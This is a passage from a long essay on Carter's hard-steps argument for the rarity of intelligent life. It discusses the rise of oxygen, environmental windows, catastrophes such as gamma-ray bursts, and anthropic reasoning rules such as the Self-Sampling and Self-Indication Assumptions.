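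Prokopenko and colleagues' account is compatible with the early date of the genetic code. Chemical systems that did not develop a code early might have settled into a stable state without one, such as a network of RNA molecules, and been unable to develop one later. The code would then appear early or never, much like Hanson's "try-once" steps, and its date would not be evidence of how probable it was. The code's uniqueness is also only weak evidence that it was improbable. Prokopenko and colleagues themselves describe how early cells may have exchanged genes and converged on a shared code, in which case several rival codes could have preceded the one that survives.

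A narrow path also need not be improbable, because the probability depends on the number of attempts. In the Stag Hunt, suppose hunters live in isolated groups of four and each happens to cooperate one time in ten. All four will cooperate in one group in 10,000, which is unlikely for any particular group but almost certain to happen somewhere among a million groups. Prokopenko and colleagues do not estimate how many populations of early cells or early humans came near the threshold, and without that number we cannot infer from their argument how often life on other planets would cross it.

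## Whether Earth's environment set the pace

The calculations so far assume that each step could happen at any time after the previous one. But for most of Earth's history, the air held too little oxygen for a human to breathe. If evolution had to wait for the planet to change, geology and chemistry account for part of the four billion years, and we can't treat all of it as a biological waiting time. This would also cast doubt on Carter's premise that the timescales of biology and the Sun are independent, because a planet's air depends partly on the light of its star.

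### Oxygen and starlight

In *How Rare Are Extraterrestrial Civilizations and When Did They Emerge?* (1999), the astrophysicist Livio described one way to link the two timescales. Ultraviolet light with wavelengths of 260 to 290 nanometres is lethal to cells, and ozone is the only likely atmospheric gas that blocks it well. Ozone forms from oxygen, so life could not spread onto land until enough oxygen had built up. In Livio's account, ultraviolet light of shorter wavelengths split water vapour for 2.4 billion years, raising oxygen to about a thousandth of its present level. Oxygen then took another 1.6 billion years to reach a tenth of its present level, which was enough for an ozone shield.

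The first phase is shorter around stars that emit more of this short-wave light, and these are the hot stars that burn out early. Livio derived an approximate relation:

τ_l / τ_* ≈ 0.4 × (τ_* / τ_☉)^1.7

Here τ_l is the time until life can spread onto land, τ_* the star's lifetime and τ_☉ the Sun's lifetime of about 10 Gyr. Around a star that lasts 5 Gyr, land life could appear after 0.6 Gyr. Around one that lasts 17 Gyr, it would appear just as the star died, and around longer-lived stars it never would. Small, long-lived stars outnumber large ones, so many of the stars that get land life have lifetimes close to 17 Gyr. By Livio's formulas, about half of all stars that get land life would get it at least 40% of the way through their lifetimes. A rough match between τ_l and τ_*, like ours, would then be normal, and we could not infer from it that civilisations are rare.

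Livio offered the relation only as an illustration and later, in *Cosmology and Life*, called it a "simple toy-model". Later work weakens it, since Mills and colleagues describe photosynthesis as the only considerable source of atmospheric oxygen. The relation also assumes part of what it should explain, because the 0.4 is Earth's 4 Gyr divided by the Sun's 10. Livio considered stars with lifetimes of roughly 5 to 25 Gyr, and the ratio changes only about fifteenfold across that range. If oxygen had built up a thousand times faster, none of these stars would show a near match.

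In a 2007 reply, Carter first supposed that some astrophysical cause had kept oxygen low until the last billion years. With another billion years to come, the window for intelligence would be about two billion years long, and the number of hard steps would fall from five or six to one or two. But he found such a late rise hard to explain by astrophysics, and preferred the palaeontologist William Schopf's view that it was a product of evolution. Photosynthesis releases oxygen, but the gas accumulates only if some of the carbon in dead organisms is buried before it recombines with oxygen. Schopf suggested that sexual reproduction sped up evolution and so produced new organisms that buried more carbon. If so, the rise of oxygen resulted from a hard step, and the time before the rise still counts as part of the window.

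### Windows that opened late

Mills and colleagues developed the environmental explanation in much more detail. They asked what each of the five most popular candidates for hard steps needed and when Earth first provided it. The table gives oxygen as a percentage of its present level.

| Step | Main requirement | When Earth met it | When the step happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Origin of life | Liquid water and an end to sterilising impacts | Between 4.5 and 3.9 Gya | By about 3.7 Gya |
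| Oxygen-producing photosynthesis | Perhaps seas cooler than about 70 °C, or enough land and fresh water | Unknown | Before 2.4 Gya |
| Eukaryotes | 0.001–0.4% oxygen | 2.4–2.2 Gya, perhaps earlier | About 1.8 Gya |
| Animals | Roughly 0.1–1% oxygen | Disputed | About 0.6 Gya |
| Humans | 53–59% oxygen, and 88% for fire | 0.42–0.40 Gya | 200,000 years ago |

The oxygen limit for humans is based on the highest permanent settlements, where the air is thinnest. The limit for eukaryotes is based on two processes that their last common ancestor probably used, making steroids and respiring with oxygen. The case for photosynthesis is much less certain. Some chemical evidence suggests that the early seas were hotter than 70 °C, about the most that today's cyanobacteria can tolerate, but many climate modellers estimate 0 to 40 °C.

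Oxygen was at most a trace gas until the *Great Oxidation*, 2.4 to 2.2 billion years ago. It then stayed well below its present level for more than a billion years, and stabilised near that level only about 400 million years ago. Humans could therefore have lived on Earth only during the last 9% of its history.

On this view, humans appeared less than a third of the way through the period when they could live on Earth, if the planet has 0.9 Gyr left, and less than a fifth if it has 1.8 Gyr left. Both figures count from when the air became reliably breathable, 0.4 Gyr before humans appeared. The slow rise of oxygen would explain the delay, for which Carter could think of no reason. Mills and colleagues keep his selection effect but apply it to the environment. We could not have found ourselves on the early Earth, when the air had no oxygen, just as we could not have found ourselves living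 before there were rocky planets.

Rising oxygen removes a barrier to the evolution of animals and humans but does not cause it. It can therefore explain why a step did not happen sooner, but not how it happened. Mills and colleagues offer their account as a testable alternative to the hard-steps model, not a refutation of it.

The evidence that the environment set the pace is better for some steps than for others. Humans clearly need oxygen, and Earth became able to support them only late in its history. Eukaryotes appeared about 2 billion years after the first life, but only about half a billion years after the Great Oxidation. The second gap may have been even shorter. *Chance and purpose in the evolution of biospheres* (Donoghue, Lenton and colleagues, 2025) describes new microfossils from northern Australia that seem to be eukaryotes and are hundreds of millions of years older than those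 found before.

The case that Earth's environment set the pace is weakest for animals. Donoghue and colleagues cite a review by Kasting and Ji, who think oxygen stayed at around 10% of its present level from the Great Oxidation until near the end of the Proterozoic, 540 million years ago. That is at least ten times what animals need, so there would have been enough oxygen for them more than a billion years before they appeared. Mills and colleagues cite other estimates that put oxygen near or below the level they need until shortly before animals evolved.

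One experiment suggests that a little oxygen might be worse than none for the evolution of large organisms. Researchers grew clusters of yeast cells at 0%, 27% and 72% of the present oxygen level. The clusters grew much larger at 0% and 72% but stayed close to their original size at 27%. Low oxygen might therefore have held back the first large organisms even once there was enough to breathe. But yeast is a poor stand-in for the ancestors of animals, which probably had whip-like flagella that could drive oxygenated water through a colony.

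### What a shorter wait implies

If the human window opened 0.4 Gya, our date is no longer evidence that intelligence evolves slowly, and is only weak evidence that it evolves quickly. We can repeat the earlier calculation for a single random event, starting when the air became breathable. If the window stays open for another 0.9 Gyr, a mean wait of 0.4 Gyr explains our date only 1.2 times as well as a mean wait of a trillion Gyr. If it stays open for another 1.8 Gyr, the shorter wait explains our date twice as well.

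Snyder-Beattie and colleagues found much the same when they tested whether a late rise in oxygen would overturn their conclusion that intelligence is rare. They reran their analysis with two transitions, the arrival of vertebrates on land and the evolution of intelligence. Land vertebrates could not evolve until oxygen rose, which the team dated to 0.8 Gya, and intelligence could not evolve until land vertebrates appeared 0.34 Gya. The first transition therefore took only 0.46 Gyr and the second only 0.34 Gyr. Fast transition rates became more probable, but there was still a more than 60% probability that the rates were slow enough to give intelligence less than a one in 10^12 chance of evolving.

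The result changes little because late oxygen shortens both the window and the waits. With 1 Gyr left, the window is 1.8 Gyr long, and the dates are only about 1.5 times as likely if the mean waits equal the observed ones as they are if the mean waits are arbitrarily long. As in the main analysis, the result depends mostly on the prior, and the prior used again seems to be wider than the published one. With the stated upper limit, the share below one in 10^12 would be a little over a quarter.

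Snyder-Beattie and colleagues say a rival theory must explain every long wait, and Mills and colleagues only partly do so. Eukaryotes needed oxygen, which helps explain the wait for them. The gap of more than a billion years between eukaryotes and animals is harder to explain, because the evidence about oxygen in that period conflicts.

Oxygen also does little to explain the timing of the genetic code and language, the two bottlenecks that Prokopenko and colleagues cite against the environmental model. The code arose when Earth had almost no free oxygen, and vertebrates lived on land for more than 300 million years before any of them developed language.

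### What set the date of oxygen

If a lack of oxygen delayed evolution, we need to know why oxygen took so long to accumulate and whether it usually does. Mills and colleagues argue that once photosynthesis began to release oxygen, the gas was bound to accumulate. They consider two possibilities. Photosynthesis may have evolved just before the Great Oxidation and, within about 100,000 years, released more oxygen than reactions with other gases could remove. Or it may have evolved hundreds of millions of years earlier, with oxygen accumulating only after slow changes in volcanoes and the crust as Earth's interior cooled.

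If oxygen accumulated within 100,000 years after oxygen-producing photosynthesis evolved, geology caused almost none of the delay. In that case, the photosynthesis itself took about 2 Gyr to evolve after the first oceans formed. Seas that were too hot would explain that wait, but a hard step would explain it equally well.

Watson, replying in August 2025, combined delays with hard steps. He accepts that Earth's surface had to change before complex life could evolve, but thinks that improbable biological events set off the changes. His best candidate is oxygen-producing photosynthesis. Evidence of brief traces of oxygen as early as 2.9 Gya implies a delay of about half a billion years before the Great Oxidation. During that time the surface slowly oxidised as microbes produced methane, which carried hydrogen to the upper atmosphere, where it escaped into space.

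Watson's other candidate is the origin of eukaryotes. In his account, some of their descendants formed lichen-like partnerships more than a billion years later and colonised the land. They broke down rock, which drew carbon dioxide out of the air and brought on severe ice ages. The ice may have isolated small populations in which cells could evolve to cooperate without being overrun by cheats, and this could have led to animals. He concedes that eukaryotes may instead have been a nearly inevitable result of oxygen, since they appeared fairly soon after it.

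With these delays included, Watson finds two or three hard steps. We can check this with the earlier formula, time elapsed divided by time left. Subtracting 1.5 Gyr of delays from the 4.4 Gyr since the first oceans leaves 2.9 Gyr. This implies 3.2 steps if Earth has 0.9 Gyr left and 1.6 if it has 1.8 Gyr.

Geology plays a larger part in a model by Horne and colleagues, which Donoghue and colleagues summarise. In the model, the earlier photosynthesis evolves, the longer oxygen takes to accumulate, because of the availability of phosphorus, a nutrient that limits growth. An earlier start would therefore have brought the rise of oxygen forward by less than the head start. The model supports the idea that conditions on the planet, and not just when photosynthesis happened to evolve, determined when oxygen rose.

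Even so, a geological delay only moves the coincidence that Carter noticed from the timing of intelligence to the timing of breathable air. Suppose that the time from the first oceans to breathable air varies between planets from 0.1 to 100 Gyr, with each order of magnitude equally probable, and that intelligence always follows 0.4 Gyr later. With a habitable window of 5.3 Gyr, more than half of the planets would produce intelligence, but only about 5% of those would have taken as long as Earth did to develop breathable air.

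Mills and colleagues suggest that Earth's environment may have developed more slowly than those of other planets. Intelligence could then evolve more easily elsewhere, but our position would be unusual, since most civilisations would live on the faster planets. Alternatively, oxygen may usually take far longer to build up than planets stay habitable, and Earth may have been one of the few where it did so in time. They call this possibility a "geologic" hard step, and accept that it would preserve a version of Carter's model even if every biological step were easy.

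The remaining possibility is that oxygen typically takes about 4 Gyr on planets like ours, and that this is close to the length of the window by coincidence. Carter's argument that such a near match is improbable depends on our ignorance of how fast evolution works, whereas we understand the cooling of a planet and the chemistry of its crust much better. If the range for oxygen runs from 0.1 to 100 Gyr, the prior probability that its typical time falls within a factor of three of the 5.3 Gyr window is about 32%. The same calculation gave only 6% for the mean wait for intelligence, because its range was far wider. A chance match with the Sun's timescale is therefore easier to accept for geology than for evolution.

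Robin Hanson grants on Overcoming Bias that each of the great steps might have been waiting for suitable conditions, but he has two objections to this explanation. One is that the intervals between steps are similar. The other is that we see no civilisations spreading through space, from which he infers that such civilisations must be extremely rare, perhaps one per million galaxies. If none of the steps behind us was hard, something else must stop nearly all planets from producing one. It could be a try-once step, which a planet has only one chance to pass, or an obstacle that still lies ahead of us.

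Mills and colleagues allow for try-once steps. For example, a planet's mass, composition and distance from its star might decide at the outset whether oxygen can ever build up in its air. They also note that most astronomers who search for signals are not puzzled by finding none, because they have searched so little. That is a good explanation for the lack of radio signals, but a less convincing one for the absence of civilisations that spread, since the Galaxy is old enough for one to have crossed it many times.

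### Catastrophes that reset evolution

Repeated disasters could also have delayed evolution by destroying its progress. Ćirković and colleagues consider gamma-ray bursts, which are explosions from collapsing or merging stars. According to one calculation they cite, a burst in our galaxy could kill eukaryotes up to about 46,000 light-years away. Such bursts were more frequent in the past. If they kept setting life back across the Galaxy until they became rare enough, many planets might now be reaching intelligence at about the same time as Earth, after a long period in which planets like ours were rare.

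They tested the idea with a simple simulation of a million habitable planets over 12 billion years. They gave each planet a random biological timescale for evolving intelligence, and each burst had some probability of resetting a planet's evolution to the start. When that probability was high, the number of planets with intelligence stayed level for about a billion years at a time and then jumped. The planets' histories were no longer independent in that case, because the bursts set the pace on all of them.

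The simulation shows how the timing could work, but it can't show that intelligence is common. Ćirković and colleagues drew the biological timescales from a log-uniform distribution between 0.1 Gyr and 10 million Gyr, so about a quarter of the planets had a timescale shorter than the age of the Galaxy before any burst occurred. If the distribution had started at a million Gyr, bursts could still have synchronised the successes, but there would have been very few of them.

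Snyder-Beattie and Bonsall studied how catastrophes would affect the timing of steps that really are hard, using a model of evolution as a chain of stages in which a catastrophe can send life back to an earlier stage. One version had six hard steps, each with an average wait a thousand times as long as the habitable window, and life was fragile until it had completed the third. When catastrophes were frequent, life on the planets that eventually produced intelligence completed the first three steps almost together, and the other three were spread evenly over the remaining time.

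The reason is another selection effect. With a hundred catastrophes per window, a fragile stage on a planet like Earth would last about 50 million years on average, and life could get past it only if the next step happened within roughly that time. Catastrophes remove the slow histories without speeding up evolution on any planet. They also make success much rarer, since life would have only about a one in 100,000 chance of completing the next step before the next catastrophe.

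This weakens two arguments from the spacing of steps. Watson had excluded some early transitions because they came too close together for more than one to be hard, but all of them could have been hard if life was fragile until the last was complete. Hanson's doubt that any great step fell in the past half billion years also assumes no such effect. If complex life is more vulnerable than simple life, hard steps should come faster towards the present, much as complexity has increased in the last 500 million years. The hard-steps model can then fit both evenly spaced and clustered steps, which makes it more flexible but harder to test.

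Snyder-Beattie and Bonsall also tested whether catastrophes alone could have caused the delay. They gave each of five steps a mean wait of a tenth of the window, so that without catastrophes 97% of planets would have produced intelligence in time. They then made the last three steps vulnerable to catastrophes that became rarer over time. The other two steps happened early in the model, which does not fit Earth's history well. Gamma-ray bursts mainly harm life on land and in shallow water, yet eukaryotes took more than a billion years to appear, and complex animals took about another billion.

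Intelligence also arrived at times that varied too much between planets for a synchronised start. Some civilisations would be hundreds of millions of years older than ours, and we see no trace of them. This objection is weaker, because it assumes we would have noticed them. The fossil record is a better test. If disasters had delayed intelligence, we might expect to find many earlier episodes in which animals colonised the land or evolved large brains and were then wiped out. Instead, vertebrates reached the land only 0.34 Gya, and animals with bodies large enough for a human-sized brain have existed for hundreds of millions of years.

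### Testing the windows

Mills and colleagues propose that biologists check whether the supposedly unique steps happened only once. They also propose that geologists and biologists work out more exactly what each step required, including temperature, acidity and salinity as well as oxygen, and compare this with reconstructions of the ancient environment. The environmental explanation would fail for any step that conditions had allowed long before it happened. The evidence on animals already comes close to showing this, and a firm measurement of oxygen between 1.8 and 0.8 Gya would do much to settle the matter.

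The other test is to examine the atmospheres of distant planets. If no step is hard, telescopes should find Earth-like planets with atmospheres like those of each stage of Earth's past, from little oxygen on the youngest to plenty on the oldest. If the origin of life is hard, few planets will show any sign of it. Watson expects something in between, with some atmospheres like early Earth's but probably none rich in oxygen produced by life.

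Finding oxygen-rich air on several old planets would thus be strong evidence against Watson's account. It would not show that intelligence is common, because the steps to animals and to language could still be hard. Mills and colleagues also predict that signs of technology should be common on sufficiently old Earth-like planets. Searching for those signs would test the whole path to technology, but finding none would be ambiguous, since civilisations might be short-lived or hard to detect.

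### Planets with a different chemical history

If geology set the pace, Earth's four billion years apply only to planets whose air changed in much the same way. These are a much smaller group than rocky planets with oceans. They would need a similar mass and composition, a similar balance between oxygen production and loss, and probably a similar history of volcanoes and continents. Nobody knows how common such planets are, or whether Earth was fast or slow among planets with life.

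The planetary scientist Christopher McKay has argued that plate tectonics kept Earth's oxygen low for a long time. He suggested that on a planet without plate tectonics, the period before abundant animal life might last only about 100 million years, compared with roughly 4 billion on Earth. On other planets, volcanic gases and rocks might consume oxygen as fast as photosynthesis produced it, so the air would never become breathable.

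It can be unclear whether a different environment would speed up or slow down the evolution of complex life. *Possible favored Great Oxidation Event scenario on exoplanets around M-Stars* (2026) found that ultraviolet light from the small red star TRAPPIST-1 helps oxygen accumulate once photosynthesis has begun, so complex life might become possible much earlier than it did on Earth. But Earth's kind of photosynthesis runs on visible light, and *Dearth of Photosynthetically Active Radiation Suggests No Complex Life* (2026) points out that cool stars supply much less of it. Oxygen production around stars like TRAPPIST-1 could therefore be too slow for complex life to evolve at all.

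On planets that share Earth's chemical history, beings that need as much oxygen as we do could not appear much sooner than the four billion years they took here, however quickly evolution worked. They might still appear much later or never, because the 400 million years between breathable air and humans on Earth fit a very improbable last step nearly as well as an easy one.

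## Which observers we should count ourselves among

Carter divided the probability of our arrival date by the chance that intelligence arises before a planet becomes uninhabitable, because planets where it doesn't arise have no observers. With that division, our arrival date sets no upper limit on the average time intelligence takes to arise. The division is correct if we should treat ourselves as a random pick from the observers who exist. If we should also take our existence as evidence that observers are common, that evidence cancels the division, and Earth becomes close to an ordinary sample of one.

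The argument therefore involves both a reference class of planets, to which Earth belongs, and a reference class of observers we might have been.

### Two rules

*Anthropic Bias* (Bostrom 2002) gives a philosophical account of both rules. Under the *Self-Sampling Assumption* (SSA), we reason as if we were picked at random from all the observers in our reference class who actually exist. Under the *Self-Indication Assumption* (SIA), our existence favours each hypothesis in proportion to the number of observers who would exist if it were true. Bostrom accepts SSA and rejects SIA.

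Snyder-Beattie and colleagues illustrate SIA with two possible universes, one with 10 civilisations like ours and one with 10 billion. Suppose we have no other reason to think either universe more likely, and all civilisations are the same size. Our existence leaves the odds even under SSA alone, since both universes contain observers, but under SIA the odds become a billion to one in favour of the universe with more civilisations.

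Bostrom supports even odds by imagining that we ask every intelligent species in the cosmos whether intelligence evolved on its planet. They would all say yes, however rare they were, so our own yes is no evidence that intelligence evolves easily. Some philosophers, including Ian Hacking and Roger White, think this misdescribes the evidence. They think we have to explain why intelligence arose on this particular planet, which is less surprising if it arises easily. The same disagreement explains the two answers to Baak and Snoek's question about a second civilisation. They get 42% by taking as given only that somebody exists. The rival figure, 63%, comes from taking Earth's success as given and is also the answer under SIA.

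Carter's argument needs SSA or something very like it. In *The Self-Sampling Assumption in Science*, a chapter of the same book, Bostrom points out that a large universe contains evolutionary histories of almost every kind, with intelligence arising early on some planets and late on others. The date it arose on Earth can count for or against a theory only if we can infer the date we should expect to see from the spread of dates across the universe, and SSA lets us do that.

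Nothing picked us at random from a pool of observers, and *Antropocentric Bias* objects that reasoning as if something had does not connect with the selection effects statisticians ordinarily study. Brewer and colleagues treat the random pick as a way to express ignorance. A game-show contestant can give each of three doors a one-third chance of hiding the prize without believing that anyone placed it at random.

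We could also pick a civilisation at random instead of an observer. The two methods give the same result only if all civilisations have equally many members. Suppose that each civilisation keeps a steady population until its planet's window closes, so that early ones have more members in total. If we pick an observer, our late date would then favour a very slow rate over a mean wait of 1 Gyr by 25 to 1, instead of the 15 to 1 found earlier.

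### How SIA cancels Carter's correction

The table shows how many civilisations to expect on a million suitable planets, each with a window of 5.3 Gyr, if intelligence on each planet depends on a single random event. It also shows how many of those civilisations would arise within 5 million years of our own date, 4.4 Gyr after the first oceans.

| Mean wait | Civilisations | Civilisations with our date | Share with our date |
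|---|---|---|---|
| 1 Gyr | 995,000 | 123 | 0.012% |
| 4.4 Gyr | 700,000 | 836 | 0.12% |
| 10 Gyr | 411,000 | 644 | 0.16% |
| 100 Gyr | 52,000 | 96 | 0.19% |
| 1,000 Gyr | 5,300 | 10 | 0.19% |

Under SSA, we compare the shares in the last column, which level off as the mean grows. Under SIA, we compare the numbers of civilisations that have our date, which fall towards zero as the mean grows. A mean of 4.4 Gyr therefore does better than one of 1,000 Gyr by 84 to 1 under SIA, but slightly worse under SSA. In the fishing club example, under SSA we use only the times on the photographs' labels. Under SIA, we also consider how many photographs there would be, because a fuller wall is more likely to include ours.

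The algebra is short. Under SSA, the likelihood of a rate λ, given arrival at time t in a window of length T, is the truncated one from Carter's argument:

λe^(−λt) / (1 − e^(−λT))

Under SIA, we multiply this by the expected number of observers. If the number of suitable planets and the population of each civilisation are fixed, that number is proportional to the chance of success, 1 − e^(−λT). The two factors cancel and leave

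λe^(−λt)

This is the ordinary likelihood of a waiting time, which we would use for a planet chosen in advance. Carter's correction and SIA also cancel for a chain of steps, because the correction divides by the chance of completing the whole chain and SIA multiplies by that chance.

So the mean wait again has an upper limit, and its range is again the roughly 1 to 158 Gyr that came from ignoring selection. The upper limit of the prior also matters much less. It largely determined how rare intelligence seemed in the calculation by Snyder-Beattie and colleagues, but under SIA the likelihood is almost zero long before the mean reaches 10^10 Gyr.

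Snyder-Beattie and colleagues checked this by weighting every combination of rates by its chance of producing intelligence. Extremely slow rates held most of the probability before the weighting and almost none after it. We estimated the change for their case with two transitions, life and intelligence. Rates that give intelligence more than a 1% chance of arising in time hold less than a tenth of the probability without SIA and about 98% with it. Both calculations use the same dates and prior.

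The choice between SSA and SIA matters much less for very high rates. A mean wait of 0.5 Gyr is poorly supported under both, because few civilisations would then appear as late as ours.

### The presumptuous philosopher

Bostrom's best-known objection to SIA is a story about a presumptuous philosopher. Two cosmological theories fit the evidence equally well, but one implies that the universe contains ten trillion intelligent species and the other implies ten. A philosopher who accepts SIA concludes, without doing any experiment, that the theory with more species is a trillion times more likely. If an experiment then supports the other theory, she dismisses the result, because fraud or a faulty instrument is far more probable than one in a trillion.

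Snyder-Beattie and colleagues set SIA aside partly for this reason. They add that it practically guarantees an enormous or infinite universe before any astronomical evidence is considered. SIA also makes it hard to dismiss a theory that every planet has a huge number of copies "on other planes", because the extra observers outweigh any implausibility. They do not claim to have settled the matter, and call the implications of SIA poorly understood.

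The most persuasive defence of SIA starts with a case where its conclusion does not seem presumptuous. In *Puzzles of Anthropic Reasoning Resolved Using Full Non-indexical Conditioning*, Neal (2006) describes a sailor who stays with a woman in each of two ports and tosses a coin to decide how many children to have. If it lands tails, he has a child with each woman, and if it lands heads, he has one child, with the woman whose port comes first in a guidebook he has not yet read. You are his child, and you do not know which port comes first. Your mother had a 50% chance of having his child if the coin landed heads, and was certain to have one if it landed tails. The chance that you are an only child is therefore one third, and your existence is evidence for tails, the outcome with more children.

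In this case a particular mother might not have had a child. Earth is in a similar position if we hold the number of suitable planets fixed and ask how often they produce intelligence. If intelligence arises easily, Earth had a better chance of producing us.

The physicist Ken Olum defended SIA with an example from astronomy. In 1983 Leonid Marochnik proposed that Earth-like planets form only in a narrow ring of the galaxy, where stars keep pace with the spiral arms. Suppose the ring holds a tenth of the galaxy's stars, and we initially find his theory as plausible as the alternative, that such planets form everywhere. Under SIA, our existence favours the alternative by 10 to 1. If we then learn that the Sun lies in the ring, as Marochnik reported, that favours his theory by 10 to 1, so the odds are even again. Under SSA, the odds start even, and learning the Sun's position shifts them to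 10 to 1 in favour of his theory.

Neal argues that even odds are the right result, and compares the question to asking whether a certain fish lives only in acidic lakes. If we find the fish in a nearby lake that we already know is acidic, we learn nothing about the other lakes. By the same reasoning, if only one suitable planet in ten had a large moon, Earth's large moon would be no evidence under SIA that intelligence needs one, while under SSA it would favor that hypothesis by 10 to 1.

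He supports this with a thought experiment. Suppose a dozen intelligent beings live in the atmosphere of every star, including the Sun, and we can discuss astronomy with them. They exist whether or not their star has planets, so our presence on Earth is an ordinary observation for them. They would take it as evidence that planets are everywhere, then return to even odds on learning that the Sun lies in the ring. If we use SSA with only planet-dwellers in our class, we end at 10 to 1 for the ring, although we have exactly the same information as the star-beings. Putting both kinds of being in one class restores agreement, but the star-beings must then favour the ring theory before they observe anything, merely because it makes beings like them a larger share of the total.

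This is a strong argument for SIA when theories differ in how densely observers occur. It does not help when they differ in the size of the universe, as in the original story, because then there is no fixed number of planets that might have failed to produce observers. Olum suggested giving each theory a prior probability inversely proportional to the size of the universe it predicts, which would exactly offset SIA. Neal finds this contrived, doubts that anyone has a sound basis for such priors, and concludes that the story refutes neither side. Carter's question is about how often a given kind of planet produces observers, so the argument for SIA is strongest in the kind of case where SIA most undermines his conclusion.

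The preference for crowded universes also has a limit, since we have seen no other civilisations. Neal models this by letting p stand for the chance that someone with our memories arises on Earth if no other species interferes. Other species become more common in proportion to p, and each has some chance of colonising Earth before we evolve, or of making itself known to us. If μ is the expected number that would do so, the chance that we exist and have seen nobody is proportional to

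p × e^(−μ)

The first factor increases as evolution gets easier and the second decreases, and their product is greatest when μ is 1. If we give p a log-uniform prior and hold the chance of interference fixed, there is a 90% probability that μ lies between about 0.05 and 3. Under SIA we should then expect other civilisations to be about as common as they can be without usually having reached us.

Neal also shows that the effect on any single biological factor can be small. He starts one example with an average estimate of 0.111 for the chance that multicellular life evolves from single cells. Without interference between species, the estimate rises to 0.137. With a strong potential for interference, it stays at 0.111, because the adjustment is spread across many other factors. The absence of alien visitors also lowers his estimates of how often civilisations survive and travel, which makes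 our own prospects look worse.

### What SSA costs

SSA without SIA leads to the *doomsday argument*, which John Leslie developed and attributed to Carter. Roughly 60 billion humans have been born so far. Suppose we think we are equally likely to die out soon, after 100 billion humans in total, or to settle the galaxy and reach 100 trillion. If we are a random pick from all humans, the probability of having our birth rank of about 60 billion is one in 100 billion if we die out soon and one in 100 trillion if we settle the galaxy. Taking our birth rank into account lowers the chance that we settle the galaxy from 50% to 0.1%. SIA favors the larger population by a factor of a thousand, which exactly cancels this effect.

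Leslie accepted the conclusion. Neal rejects it mainly because it depends on the reference class. If apes count as observers, our rank changes. If our descendants put computers in their brains and no longer count, the argument gives no reason to doubt a future galaxy full of them. He also considers counting intellectual communities instead of individuals. There were many isolated communities in the past, but modern communications have joined them into one. A collapse of civilisation would create many more, while a galactic civilisation might remain one, so the same argument would make a galactic future more likely.

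SSA can also lead to conclusions about astronomy without any observations, which is hardly less presumptuous than the philosopher's announcement. Neal imagines that there will be at most 10^12 humans, and that Jupiter, if it has intelligent inhabitants, will have 10^16 of them. If we are a random pick from all intelligent beings, we would probably be Jovians if there were any. Our being human therefore counts against the existence of Jovians by 10,000 to 1.

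Olum found a related difficulty. If even a modest share of civilisations settle their galaxies and grow to perhaps 10^19 members each, nearly all observers belong to such civilisations, and SSA makes it very surprising that we do not. He treated this as a paradox with several possible solutions, including that SSA is wrong.

One can accept Carter's conclusion without accepting every form of the doomsday argument, by choosing a different reference class for each question. But that choice needs a reason. Bostrom compares it to the choice of a prior, on which reasonable people may differ. Neal answers that a prior expresses beliefs about the world, while a reference class expresses at most an ethical judgement about who matters, which should not affect what we believe about planets.

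### Conditioning on everything we know

Neal's own proposal, *Full Non-Indexical Conditioning* (FNC), doesn't use a reference class. Under FNC, we take into account everything we know, including that someone with exactly our memories exists, but not that we are that person.

If each observer has a tiny chance ε of having exactly our memories, the chance that somebody does is very nearly ε times the number of observers who could have them. FNC therefore favours hypotheses with more such observers, and gives the same results as SSA and SIA together. That combination doesn't depend on the reference class either, because the likelihood under SSA is the number of observers with our evidence divided by the size of the class, and SIA multiplies by that size, leaving only the number with our evidence. For the date when intelligence appears, this again gives λe^(−λt).

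The method fails in a universe large enough to contain duplicates of us. Someone with our memories would then exist under almost any theory, so their existence would not be evidence for one theory over another. Neal estimates that duplicates would require a universe about 10^30,000,000,000 times as large as the part we can observe. The infinite universe that many cosmologists favour would be large enough, but he advises ignoring infinite universes for now.

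A post titled *Anthropics* objects that duplicates also make FNC inconsistent over time. Suppose there is either one of you or 100 identical copies, with equal probability. Someone with your memories exists in both cases, so the odds stay even. Each copy then watches its own long series of coin tosses. Whatever sequence you see was 100 times more likely to turn up somewhere if there were 100 copies. You therefore become 99% sure that there are 100, even though you could have predicted this change of mind before the first toss.

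Brewer and colleagues keep the full memories but restore the random pick, in a method they call *Full Indexical Conditioning* (FIC). Neal had mentioned the idea but set it aside. The evidence is that a particular reasoner, Alice, exists and was picked at random from the reference class. If the universe contains M observers, the chance that one of them is Alice is εM, and the chance of picking her is 1/M. The product is ε if there is at least one observer and zero if there are none.

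Suppose there are N suitable sites, each with a chance p of producing observers. Averaging over the possible values of M leaves ε times the chance that anyone exists at all:

1 − (1 − p)^N

With a million sites, the probability that life arises at least once is almost 1 when p is one in a thousand, 0.63 when p is one in a million, and 0.01 when p is one in 100 million. Our existence is therefore evidence against values of p well below 1/N, but it barely helps us choose among values above 1/N. Under FNC, the likelihood would be proportional to p itself. With a log-uniform prior, Alice could then spend her whole life in a prison cell and still be 99.9% sure that life arises on more than one suitable planet in a thousand. Brewer and colleagues reject FNC because they consider this a version of the presumptuous philosopher problem.

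FIC shares some of SSA's problems. It keeps the doomsday argument's penalty on large populations, which Brewer and colleagues accept as mild and correct. It also makes solipsism the best-fitting answer to which creatures are conscious, because Alice was most likely to come from a class containing only her. *The Noonday Argument* (2021) treats this consequence as a reason to reject any method that penalises theories by their number of distinguishable observers. Brewer and colleagues consider it only weak evidence for solipsism, which a sensible prior easily outweighs.

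### Whether the class of observers drops out

FIC involves a random pick, so it requires a reference class. Brewer and colleagues argue that the choice of class doesn't affect the conclusion as long as the class is large enough, and they use Wales and the United States to explain why.

Alice was born in Wales and knows nothing about the population of either country. Her chance of existing is proportional to the population of Wales, and the chance of picking her is one divided by the combined population. The likelihood is therefore the Welsh share of the combined population, whatever the size of that total. If she began with every share equally probable, the probability that Wales is the larger country rises from one half to three quarters. This moves her toward the wrong answer, but errors of this kind are unavoidable because any sound method will mislead the few people with unusual data.

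Now enlarge the class to the United Kingdom and North America. The likelihood becomes the Welsh share of this larger population, which we can split into two factors:

(Welsh share of the UK) × (UK share of the total)

If Alice's beliefs about the two factors are independent, she can study the Welsh share of the UK and ignore the rest. Enlarging the class adds another question but doesn't change her answer about the Welsh share. However, the class can be too small. If Alice includes only herself, the random pick has no effect and FIC turns into FNC. Brewer and colleagues therefore require a class at least as large as the whole population in which the share is measured. To learn the Welsh share of the UK, Alice needs a class that includes everyone in the UK.

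The argument works for countries because the size of Wales within the UK need not depend on the size of the UK within the world. In the hard-steps model, the corresponding shares depend on the same unknown rate. Suppose that every suitable planet has microbes in equal numbers, that they vastly outnumber everything else, and that we include them in the class. The likelihood again has two factors:

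(share of the class who are technological observers) × (share of technological observers with our date)

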